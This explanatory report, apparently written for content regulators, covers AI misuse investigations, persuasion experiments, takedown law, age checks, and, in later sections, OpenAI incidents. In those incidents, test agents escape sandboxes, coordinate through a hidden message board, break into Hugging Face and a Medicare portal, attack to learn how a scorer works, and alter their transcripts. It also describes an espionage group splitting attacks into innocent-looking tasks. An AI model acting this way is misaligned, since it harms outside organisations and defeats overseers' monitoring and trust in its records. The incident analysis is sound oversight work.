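Some links between accounts are much stronger evidence of common control than others. Suppose that 5% of a service's 10 million accounts were created in the same two months as a suspicious group (the numbers are invented). Creation date alone matches 500,000 accounts, nearly all of them innocent. If one account in 10,000 also connects through the same server as the group, and server use is unrelated to creation date, about 50 innocent accounts match on both. But the two may be related. For example, a VPN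 company might have launched in those two months, and its customers might have signed up for the service at the same time.

Investigators therefore have to ask what else could explain a link. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI had banned ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that generated comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs. It was also watching a set of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. X accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. Strangers often quote the same popular post, so OpenAI checked every account that had quoted this one, and all of them appeared to be fake. That made coincidence much less likely, and OpenAI judged that the two groups probably belonged to one network. Some images had also appeared in an older Chinese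 operation, but OpenAI said these were insufficient to establish a connection.

Attribution means identifying who is responsible for a campaign, and the evidence is usually stronger about who carried out the work than about who wanted it done. Anthropic traced the 70 websites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. It saw signs that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict, but could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government was directing the work. In Bangladesh, one operator used 29 Claude accounts to invent news that favoured the Awami League, a party then out of power. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved, and the fact that a campaign favours a party does not show that the party ordered it. Investigators qualify these judgements with words such as "likely" or "high confidence", which may cover only some of the claims in an attribution.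 For example, OpenAI called it likely that the tariff accounts came from China, but could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

The company then bans the accounts and trains its detection systems on what it found. It also shares indicators, such as domain and account names, that help other companies find their part of the operation. They need this help because, as OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), threat activity is seldom limited to one platform.

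Many published reports also rate how far a campaign spread, using the six categories of the Breakout Scale. OpenAI put the two Chinese campaigns in Category One, meaning the material stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond the operators' own activity. The 70 websites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but reached only Category Two because few real people responded. Anthropic put the Central African operation in Category Four because the station was broadcasting the material every day.

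### What an AI developer can and cannot see

Social networks usually discover a campaign once posts are circulating. An AI developer may see it while the operators are still planning, and may read their intentions in their own words. The Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake." Iranian operators disguised their location with private connections and foreign phone numbers, then named their institutions in conversations with Claude. But Anthropic cannot see the material once it leaves Claude, and relies on public sources and other companies' data to learn who saw it.

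Developers' statistics also describe only the people they caught. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. About two thirds had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. The sample leaves out people who hid better or ran a model on their own computers, much as reviewers who read only what a classifier flagged don't see the posts it missed.

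A developer may also have an interest in what it finds. One of the Chinese campaigns attacked the building of data centres, which OpenAI needs, and the other was linked to false claims about OpenAI itself. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to help Republicans and supporters of AI who say that foreigners are meddling in the data-centre debate. OpenAI did say plainly that the campaigns had found little audience, which Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also reported. The conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone outside the company who can check the findings, though it doesn't make them wrong.

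### The GTG-1002 case

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known misuse investigation by an AI developer, which concerned a hacking group that the company labelled GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group). In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

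Anthropic could observe much of the attack directly. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. At the peak, requests arrived several times a second. The operators targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude also misled the operators, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

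Other statements were inferences. Anthropic concluded from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic's summary under the same title attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic also thought that other developers' models were probably being used similarly, but acknowledged that it could see only how its own were used.

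The 80 to 90% figure depends heavily on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. If the shorter human times went with the shorter Claude times, and the longer with the longer, people supplied only about 3 to 5% of the working time. But people also chose the targets, approved the attacks and decided what to steal. Anthropic estimated that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, so counting those decisions instead would attribute most of the work to people.

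Outsiders doubted both the autonomy and the evidence. Several articles covered doubts about the autonomy, including Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). A news summary, *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, reported independent researchers' view that AI agents could not yet carry out tasks with many steps unaided and were little better than existing hacking tools at automating attacks. It also quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman as saying that China does not support hacking. Later tests of models' cyber ability weaken the researchers' claim about what agents could do, but they don't establish how much this group's agents did in 2025.

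The complaint about evidence has held up better. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders search their own systems for the same attack, so outsiders had little to check. Anthropic also missed an error in its own summary, which first gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

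Anthropic's September 2026 report gives outsiders more evidence to examine. In one case, a Russian-speaking espionage operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products detected the operator's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it went undetected. Anthropic named the malware families and published indicators. It said its attribution was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group. Two months earlier, Microsoft had also described the operator's method of reaching victims through hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft sees different data from Anthropic, so the agreement between their reports is stronger evidence than a second report from Anthropic would have been.

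### What practitioners expect from AI

*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how trust-and-safety specialists see these changes. The researchers, most of them at Google, consulted 43 experts from industry, academia and civil society in 15 countries. They held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025, one each on child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. On cards, participants wrote down memorable experiences with generative AI and the changes they expected within a year or two. They then discussed how attackers might use the technology. The researchers coded the cards and transcripts for common themes.

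All five groups said AI helps both attackers and defenders. A romance scammer who once wrote to a few people could now oversee many chatbots at once. Attackers with little technical skill could make fake nude pictures or write propaganda in languages they don't speak. One child-safety expert said workloads sometimes grew by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stayed flat. Participants hoped AI would sort material at scale, spare reviewers the worst images, and help investigators follow scammers' messages and money. They also wanted platforms, police and banks to share signals faster. One moderator warned that automating the easy decisions would remove work that new moderators learn from.

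These are informed expectations, and the study did not measure whether AI had changed the balance. Some of the optimism probably came from the workshop format, because the researchers gave a talk on generative AI and later asked participants to write an optimistic story about it reducing harm. The workshops also took place before the campaigns described above. Anthropic's later cases support the prediction that one person could produce far more material, but most of the influence campaigns failed to find an audience.

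An extremism expert who had experimented with jailbreaking said that models would give answers on making bombs and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The study doesn't address whether those answers would work, and a specialist would have to judge that.

### Measuring how persuasive a model is

Harmful manipulation is the frontier risk closest to content regulators' experience. It means using a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour through deception or pressure, with consequences that could be serious. Developers have disagreed about whether to treat it as a frontier risk. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised Anthropic's framework for leaving out persuasion.

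The strongest evidence on AI's ability to persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI Security Institute and Oxford first released in June as "AI systems out-persuade expert humans". It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a randomly assigned AI model or human persuader without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The effect of persuasion is the difference between the persuaded groups and the control group, in percentage points.

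The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to world debating champions. The best performers could win £10 if they were ordinary survey workers and £1,000 otherwise. The "selected" survey workers were chosen through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
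| Selected survey workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in their own experiment, whereas the other rows use an average across experiments. Measured the same way as the last row, the gap before coaching was 6.0 points. During eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Their own improvement of 1.0 point was too small to distinguish from chance.

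The AI's advantage came largely from writing more and faster. It produced about 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater produced 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

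In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, then chose how much of a real £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The participants were also paid volunteers who gave a stranger a median of 14 minutes of attention, which real campaigns find hard to get. The experiments establish that current models can out-persuade skilled people in a text chat, but they are much weaker evidence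 of how many votes or donations a campaign would win.

### Which of these skills carry over

Finding a campaign and measuring persuasion are different skills, even when both concern political messages. An investigator works out whether an operation exists and who runs it, and checks the answer against records of accounts, servers and payments. Those records can't show what readers would have believed without the campaign, so an experimenter needs random assignment and a control group. An experimenter can also get a misleading result by recruiting too few people. For example, if ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a common rule of thumb gives about 260 people in each of two groups to detect a 5-point difference between them. Detecting a 1.5-point difference, about the gap that remained between AI and humans at the follow-up, takes about 2,800 in each group.

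The skills of someone who has run investigations at a platform carry over in full to influence campaigns and ordinary scams on an AI service. The evidence now includes prompts, but investigators assess links between accounts and possible innocent explanations in the same way. For cyber espionage, only the procedure carries over, because a security specialist has to judge whether an intrusion succeeded and how much of it the model did. Investigative experience does not prepare someone to run persuasion experiments, which require training in experimental design and statistics. A content regulator that employs behavioural researchers may have people with that training in another team.

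Most content regulators, however, have supervised investigations but not run them. They can ask a platform how it found a network and what it did next, but the platform holds the login records and first judges which accounts belong together. The people with practical skill therefore work mostly at the companies, including AI developers. OpenAI has an Intelligence and Investigations team, and Anthropic has a Threat Intelligence team. Regulators could still question a report like the one on GTG-1002 quite effectively by asking how the company arrived at the 80 to 90% figure or why it withheld the technical indicators.

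## Taking content down, and responding to an AI incident

When a user or investigator finds illegal content on an online service, somebody has to decide whether to remove it. This procedure is called takedown, and the law increasingly sets a deadline for it. AI developers need a similar procedure for incidents, in which a model causes harm or gets past its controls. OpenAI had to use its incident procedure in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into other organisations' computers.

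### From a notice to a removal

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers intimate images, including realistic AI fakes, published without the consent of the person shown. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to offer a way to request removal. They must take down the image and "known identical copies" within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency that enforces this part of the Act.

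Suppose a woman finds a fake nude picture of herself on a forum. She sends the forum a link to the picture, a statement that she did not consent, her contact details and a signature. A reviewer first checks that the request comes from her or from someone she has authorised. Demanding a passport would put off many victims, but without any check, anyone could get a picture removed because they disliked it.

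The reviewer then applies the legal test by checking whether the image is intimate as the Act defines the word, whether people can identify the woman, and whether she agreed to its publication. The reviewer can usually answer the first two questions from the picture, but has little evidence about consent except the woman's statement.

If the request is valid, the forum removes the picture, looks for copies and tells the victim and the uploader. Guidance from the FTC (2026) suggests giving each request a report number and sending the victim updates, which helps the platform prove later that it acted in time. The uploader may want to appeal, but the American Act doesn't require an appeal process, and it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give uploaders reasons for the removal and a way to complain.

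The 48 hours include nights and weekends, so a platform that receives a request at 6 p.m. on Friday has until 6 p.m. on Sunday to comply. The civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). If each missed request counts as one violation, missing 100 could cost a platform about $5.3 million. The FTC has opened a website for complaints and says it is investigating violations. Inside Privacy reports that the FTC has also sent warning letters. Judging whether the Act works would also require knowing what share of valid requests platforms meet on time.

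### Finding the copies

Platforms find copies of a file by comparing hashes, which are short strings of characters or bits that software computes from each file. Identical files always have the same cryptographic hash, but changing a single pixel in an image produces a completely different one. Cryptographic hashes are therefore enough to find exact copies, but anyone can evade them by resizing the image.

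A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture does. In one simple version, the software shrinks the picture to a grey grid, nine pixels wide and eight high. It compares each pixel with its right-hand neighbour and writes 1 if the left one is brighter, otherwise 0. Suppose the brightness values in one row are:

200, 180, 185, 90, 90, 60, 75, 40, 30

The eight comparisons give 10101011. Brightening the whole picture by ten doesn't change these bits. If re-saving the picture turns the second 90 into 88, one bit changes. Eight rows give a 64-bit hash, and the software treats two pictures as copies if their hashes differ by at most a chosen number of bits.

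As with a classifier, the threshold involves a trade-off. A service with a million hashes on its list and 10 million uploads a day makes 10 trillion comparisons a day. If the hash bits of unrelated pictures were as random as coin tosses, allowing up to four differing bits would produce a false match about every three days, and allowing up to ten would produce about 100,000 a day. Real pictures share patterns, such as a bright sky above dark ground, so the true numbers would be higher. Large platforms therefore use longer hashes (Meta's PDQ has 256 bits) and may have people check doubtful matches.

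### Wrongful removals and repeat uploads

Takedown usually goes wrong in one of two ways: the platform removes something lawful, or the picture comes back.

The American Act encourages wrongful removals, because a platform can face a penalty for acting late but not for removing lawful material in good faith. Someone could exploit this to remove a news photograph, or a picture that an adult performer published willingly. If the platform then adds the picture's hash to a list it shares with other companies, they may block the picture too. Correcting the mistake means restoring the post and deleting the hash everywhere it was shared.

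Repeat uploads happen because other people have saved the picture. Cropping or mirroring it may change the hash enough to escape a match, and the picture may appear on a service that doesn't use the same list. StopNCII.org lets victims compute the hash on their own phone and share it with participating platforms without sending anyone the picture. But if an abuser generates a new fake of the same woman, its hash won't match anything on the list. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

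Regulators can measure how quickly a platform reviews reports much more easily than whether its decisions are correct. A platform could review every report within an hour and wrongly reject half of them. In May 2026 X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Its first quarterly figures met both targets. Ofcom said it would check the figures against its own tests and still had concerns about how effectively X was taking down illegal content.

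### Complaints about Grok

In early January 2026, users of X were asking Grok, a chatbot with its own account on the network, to undress people, including children, in photographs. The images appeared on X, where a moderator could remove them one by one, but Grok could make new ones faster than people could report them.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until the 9th to explain what it was doing, and opened a formal investigation on the 12th. According to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026), another law firm's summary, Ofcom examined whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content before it introduced or changed the Grok feature, and whether it had taken proportionate steps to keep such images away from users and remove them quickly. It also examined X's protection of privacy and its age checks for pornography.

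The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. On 26 January, the Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's features in the EU.

X stopped people from using the Grok account to make intimate images of others. The chatbot's developer, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), also stopped the separate Grok service from generating images of real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis. It later blocked pornographic images for British users of that service and restricted sexually explicit conversations with its companion chatbots. These safeguards needed independent testing. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* noted in October that Reuters had found Grok still producing sexualised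 images, even when users said that the people in them had not consented.

Ofcom secured the changes to the separate service by persuasion. It had no power to investigate the creation of illegal images there because of the gap in the Online Safety Act's coverage of chatbots. Critics quoted in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) objected to the government's remedy, the power to amend the Act by regulations, because Parliament could only accept or reject the new rules. In June, Ofcom (2026) said it was working with the government to make sure the new provisions were workable.

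By mid-October Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law, but had not issued a provisional view. During the investigation it had found that accounts without a confirmed age could sometimes see pornography on X, and it had dropped the part of the case about age checks once X fixed this.

A takedown team could answer many of the questions in this case, such as whether a picture was illegal, how long X left it up after the first report, and whether the reporting form worked. It could also send Grok a few hundred test requests before and after a change, using photographs of consenting adult volunteers, and count the sexualised images.

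Those counts would not show why Grok had improved. SpaceXAI might have retrained the model to refuse, or added a filter around it. A filter protects only the product it is attached to, so if the company sold the model to an app without one, the pictures could return. An AI specialist would have to run the model without any filter, or read its training records, to tell which change the company had made.

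### The attack on Hugging Face

The response to an AI incident starts when someone notices that something is wrong. The developer then has to contain the model, preserve the records, find out what happened and why, tell the people affected, and decide whether to restrict, pause or resume use of the model.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are supposed to isolate them from the internet and from each other. Some safeguards were switched off so that the test would measure the agents' full ability. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model, which OpenAI had never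 intended to release, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was also involved.

OpenAI had received several warnings. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a shared software store as a message board, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software store. The next day responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, so they took it offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' passwords. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the messages between agents were. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI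 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion independently and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face told the police and published a notice on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

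A separate alert on OpenAI's network on 19 July finally led to the answer. Responders found passwords for Hugging Face in files the agents had left on another company's service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords because of the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its models were probably responsible, and told the public the next day.

To contain the agents, responders disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the family of research models and locked away their weights, though it found another version still in use on 29 July. On 19 July, agents running a different model had found keys left over from the earlier break-in and used them to regain administrator control. Moderators face a similar problem when a different account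 reposts a picture they removed.

Someone who has managed urgent takedowns would know much of this procedure, including the duty rota, severity levels, record of decisions and calls to other companies. A content team could also follow the rule OpenAI has adopted, under which on-call staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. But on 27 June the responders had seen the message board and still let the run continue. Recognising the danger required people who understood both computer intrusions and the behaviour of AI agents, so takedown experience would help only with the procedure for this decision.

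OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning exactly what to look for.

### Finding out why the agents did it

Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating during training. One agent, told to recreate software without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded.

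OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an outside view. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others.

The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks online. METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed the automated scorer would check whether they had used the intended method. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents' existing answers would probably have passed. The difference matters for prevention because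 better protection of the answer keys would help against agents looking for answers, but would do little about agents trying to fool the scorer.

The agents also tried to falsify the record. METR found that they had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which record an agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records, but an investigator would have to check whether they do. In a moderation case, the user under investigation can delete posts but can't normally edit the platform's server logs.

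METR's investigation was independent in important ways, but limited. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use. It read around 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents, which it said were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI.

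METR has since asked for more access in such cases. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A content investigator could conduct the interviews and put together the timeline, but working out which part of the training produced a behaviour needs machine-learning expertise, which takedown experience does not provide.

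### The Medicare portal

The Australian incident happened earlier but came to light only because of the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one government website, it tried the Medicare statistics portal and found a way past the controls. It reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor.

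Emails and texts released to parliament show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident, during a review of billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
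| 11 September | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness |
| 19 September | By now the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute know |

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The government then took nine days to tell its own AI and cyber security officials. A takedown team would recognise this last delay, because notices often go to a mailbox that nobody watches at night.

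OpenAI said it had wanted to establish more facts first. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Some early notices will turn out to be wrong. But a false alarm would have taken Services Australia a few days to check, while the delay left open a weakness that somebody else could have used.

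ITPro reported in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* that the government had set up a taskforce, which is also considering whether anyone committed a crime. It is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told the hearing they would welcome.

### Reporting deadlines

Three sets of rules elsewhere already specify deadlines for reporting AI incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires them to report serious incidents without undue delay.

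| Rules | Time allowed | Clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred |
| Code of Practice (EU) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | becomes aware that its model was involved |

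The EU code also asks for updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

If all three had applied to the Medicare case, with deadlines counted from 12 August, New York would have required a report by 15 August, the EU by 17 August if the breach counted as serious, and California by 27 August. OpenAI's email came two weeks after the last of these deadlines.

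The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California's definition mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which excludes the Medicare breach. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies. The EU's category for cyber breaches fits that attack better, though it is less clear how the rules treat a research model the company never put on the market.

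OpenAI took weeks to notice what its agent had done, and none of these deadlines would have shortened that time. Reports also go to a public authority in the place that made the rule, while the victim may be in another country. Content regulators know how to run a system of deadlines and would need little training for it. They would need advice from specialists to decide whether a breach was serious, or whether a model's deception points to a larger danger.

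### What a developer can take back

A platform can restore a lawful post that a moderator removed. It can also delete a harmful post that stayed up too long and block many of the copies by their hashes, although people will already have seen it. With an AI model, the remedies depend on where its weights are.

| Location of the weights | What the developer can do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
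| Only inside the company | Stop the model and lock away or delete the weights | Damage the model has already done elsewhere |
| On the company's servers, with customers using the model online | Withdraw the model, ban accounts or add safeguards | Answers that customers have already received |
| Published for anyone to download | Stop offering the file and warn users | Copies on other people's computers |

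Hash matching barely helps with published weights. A website that hosts models could refuse a file whose hash is on a blocklist, but a little extra training changes the file and therefore its cryptographic hash. People can also run a downloaded model on their own machines, without going through a website that checks it. Publishing weights needs far more caution than leaving a post up, because the developer can't reverse it.

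OpenAI could lock away its research model because it still controlled the weights. Pausing a test by mistake also does fairly little harm, since the company loses some time and computing power and can start again. On 27 June, a pause while specialists read the agents' messages would have done much less harm than the attack that followed.

Restricting access to a model's weights only helps once somebody knows there is a problem. Takedowns normally begin with a notice from a user or a victim, but a model that was never released has no customers to complain about it, and its victims may not know it exists. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but couldn't tell whose agents were responsible. In Australia, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not written to the agency. A regulator that waits for complaints would probably have missed it too. To find such incidents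 itself, the regulator would need access to developers' internal alerts and logs, and staff who can tell which ones matter.

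## Testing age checks

When the law requires a website to keep children out, the regulator can ask how well the site's age check works, and can try it, without waiting for a complaint. Such checks are generally called age assurance. In the UK, Ofcom expects services that must exclude children to use age assurance that is "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child.

### Four kinds of age check

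| Kind | How it works | How a 17-year-old might get through |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | Software compares the photo on an identity document with a picture of the user | With a forged document, or one from an older sibling who looks similar |
| Facial age estimation | Software estimates an age from the user's face | By looking older, or holding up a photo of an adult |
| Inference | The service draws a conclusion from other facts, such as a mortgage lender's dealings with an email address | By giving a parent's email address |
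| Third-party credential | A bank, mobile network or digital identity wallet confirms that the user is an adult | By borrowing a parent's phone |

Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025) accepts that methods of all four kinds can work. It also accepts credit card checks, because British issuers give credit cards only to adults. Ofcom rules out tick boxes, typed dates of birth, debit cards and terms of service that just forbid children. A company that uses an approved method still has to show that its whole process works. For example, a valid credit card number doesn't prove that the person typing it owns the card, so the company might also send a one-time passcode.

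### Ofcom's criteria

Ofcom sets four criteria for a highly effective check:

- technical accuracy, or how well the method determines age in a laboratory test;
- robustness, or how well it does so in real use, including in poor light and when children try to get round it;
- reliability, meaning that it gives consistent answers and uses trustworthy evidence;
- fairness, meaning that it avoids or minimises bias and discrimination.

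A supervisor can turn these into questions for the company. Who took part in the laboratory test, and how many of them were 16 or 17? What share of the children passed? Can the software tell a live face from a photograph? Does anyone monitor whether its accuracy changes as the site's users change?

Ofcom names suitable measures but doesn't say what score is good enough. Companies "should be satisfied" that the results show the method works. They can run the tests themselves, use the vendor's results or hire an outside tester. The advice on fairness is also loose. Ofcom describes a method as potentially fair if it makes equal numbers of errors for different groups, but error rates would be a better comparison. If a site has ten times as many white users as black users, equal numbers of errors mean the check is wrong ten times as often for black users.

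### Choosing the threshold

Suppose, for illustration, that a facial age estimation system has no bias at any age and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years. If the site admits everyone whose estimated age is 18 or more, someone who is exactly 17 gets in whenever the estimate is at least one year too high. One year is a third of a standard deviation, so this happens about 37% of the time.

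Many British shops ask alcohol buyers who look under 25 for identification, although the legal age is 18. Ofcom wants websites that use age estimation to do something similar by setting a "challenge age" above the legal one. Anyone whose estimated age is below the challenge age has to take a second check, such as showing a document. With a challenge age of 25, a 17-year-old avoids the second check only if the estimate is at least eight years too high, which happens about 0.4% of the time. But the site also sends about 95% of 20-year-olds to the second check.

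| Pass mark | 17-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds sent to a second check | 30-year-olds sent to a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 25% | under 0.1% |
| 21 | 9% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 95% | 5% |
| 28 | 0.01% | 99.6% | 25% |

A high challenge age makes the second check much more important. If 3% of the 17-year-olds sent to that check passed it with a borrowed document, about 3.4% of all 17-year-olds would get in, nearly nine in ten of them through the second check. A regulator who examined only the face software would miss most of the 17-year-olds who got in.

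### NIST's evaluation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing test of age-estimation software. Developers anywhere can submit an algorithm for free, at most once every four months, and NIST runs it on government photographs of people whose ages are on record.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), which NIST has since updated, gives results as of August 2025 for 33 algorithms tested on around 11 million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. On the immigration office photographs, with a challenge age of 25, the share of 17-year-olds who passed ranged from 1.9% for the best algorithm to 52% for the worst. Even the best figure is about five times the 0.4% in the invented example. An unbiased system with bell-curve errors would pass 1.9% of 17-year-olds if those errors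 had a standard deviation of about 3.9 years.

The threshold involved the same kind of trade-off as the example. When Hanaoka and colleagues raised the challenge age from 25 to 28 for an algorithm made by Regula, the share of 17-year-olds who passed fell from 2.4% to 0.5%. The share of adults sent to a second check, with every age from 18 to 71 weighted equally, rose from 12.6% to 19%.

Vendors often advertise their mean absolute error, which is the average number of years by which their estimates are too high or too low. It is a poor guide to how many children will pass. For 18- to 24-year-olds in the same set of photographs, Neurotechnology's algorithm had a lower mean absolute error than Yoti's (3.7 years compared with 4.1). But at a challenge age of 25, it passed 35% of 17-year-olds, while Yoti's passed 11%.

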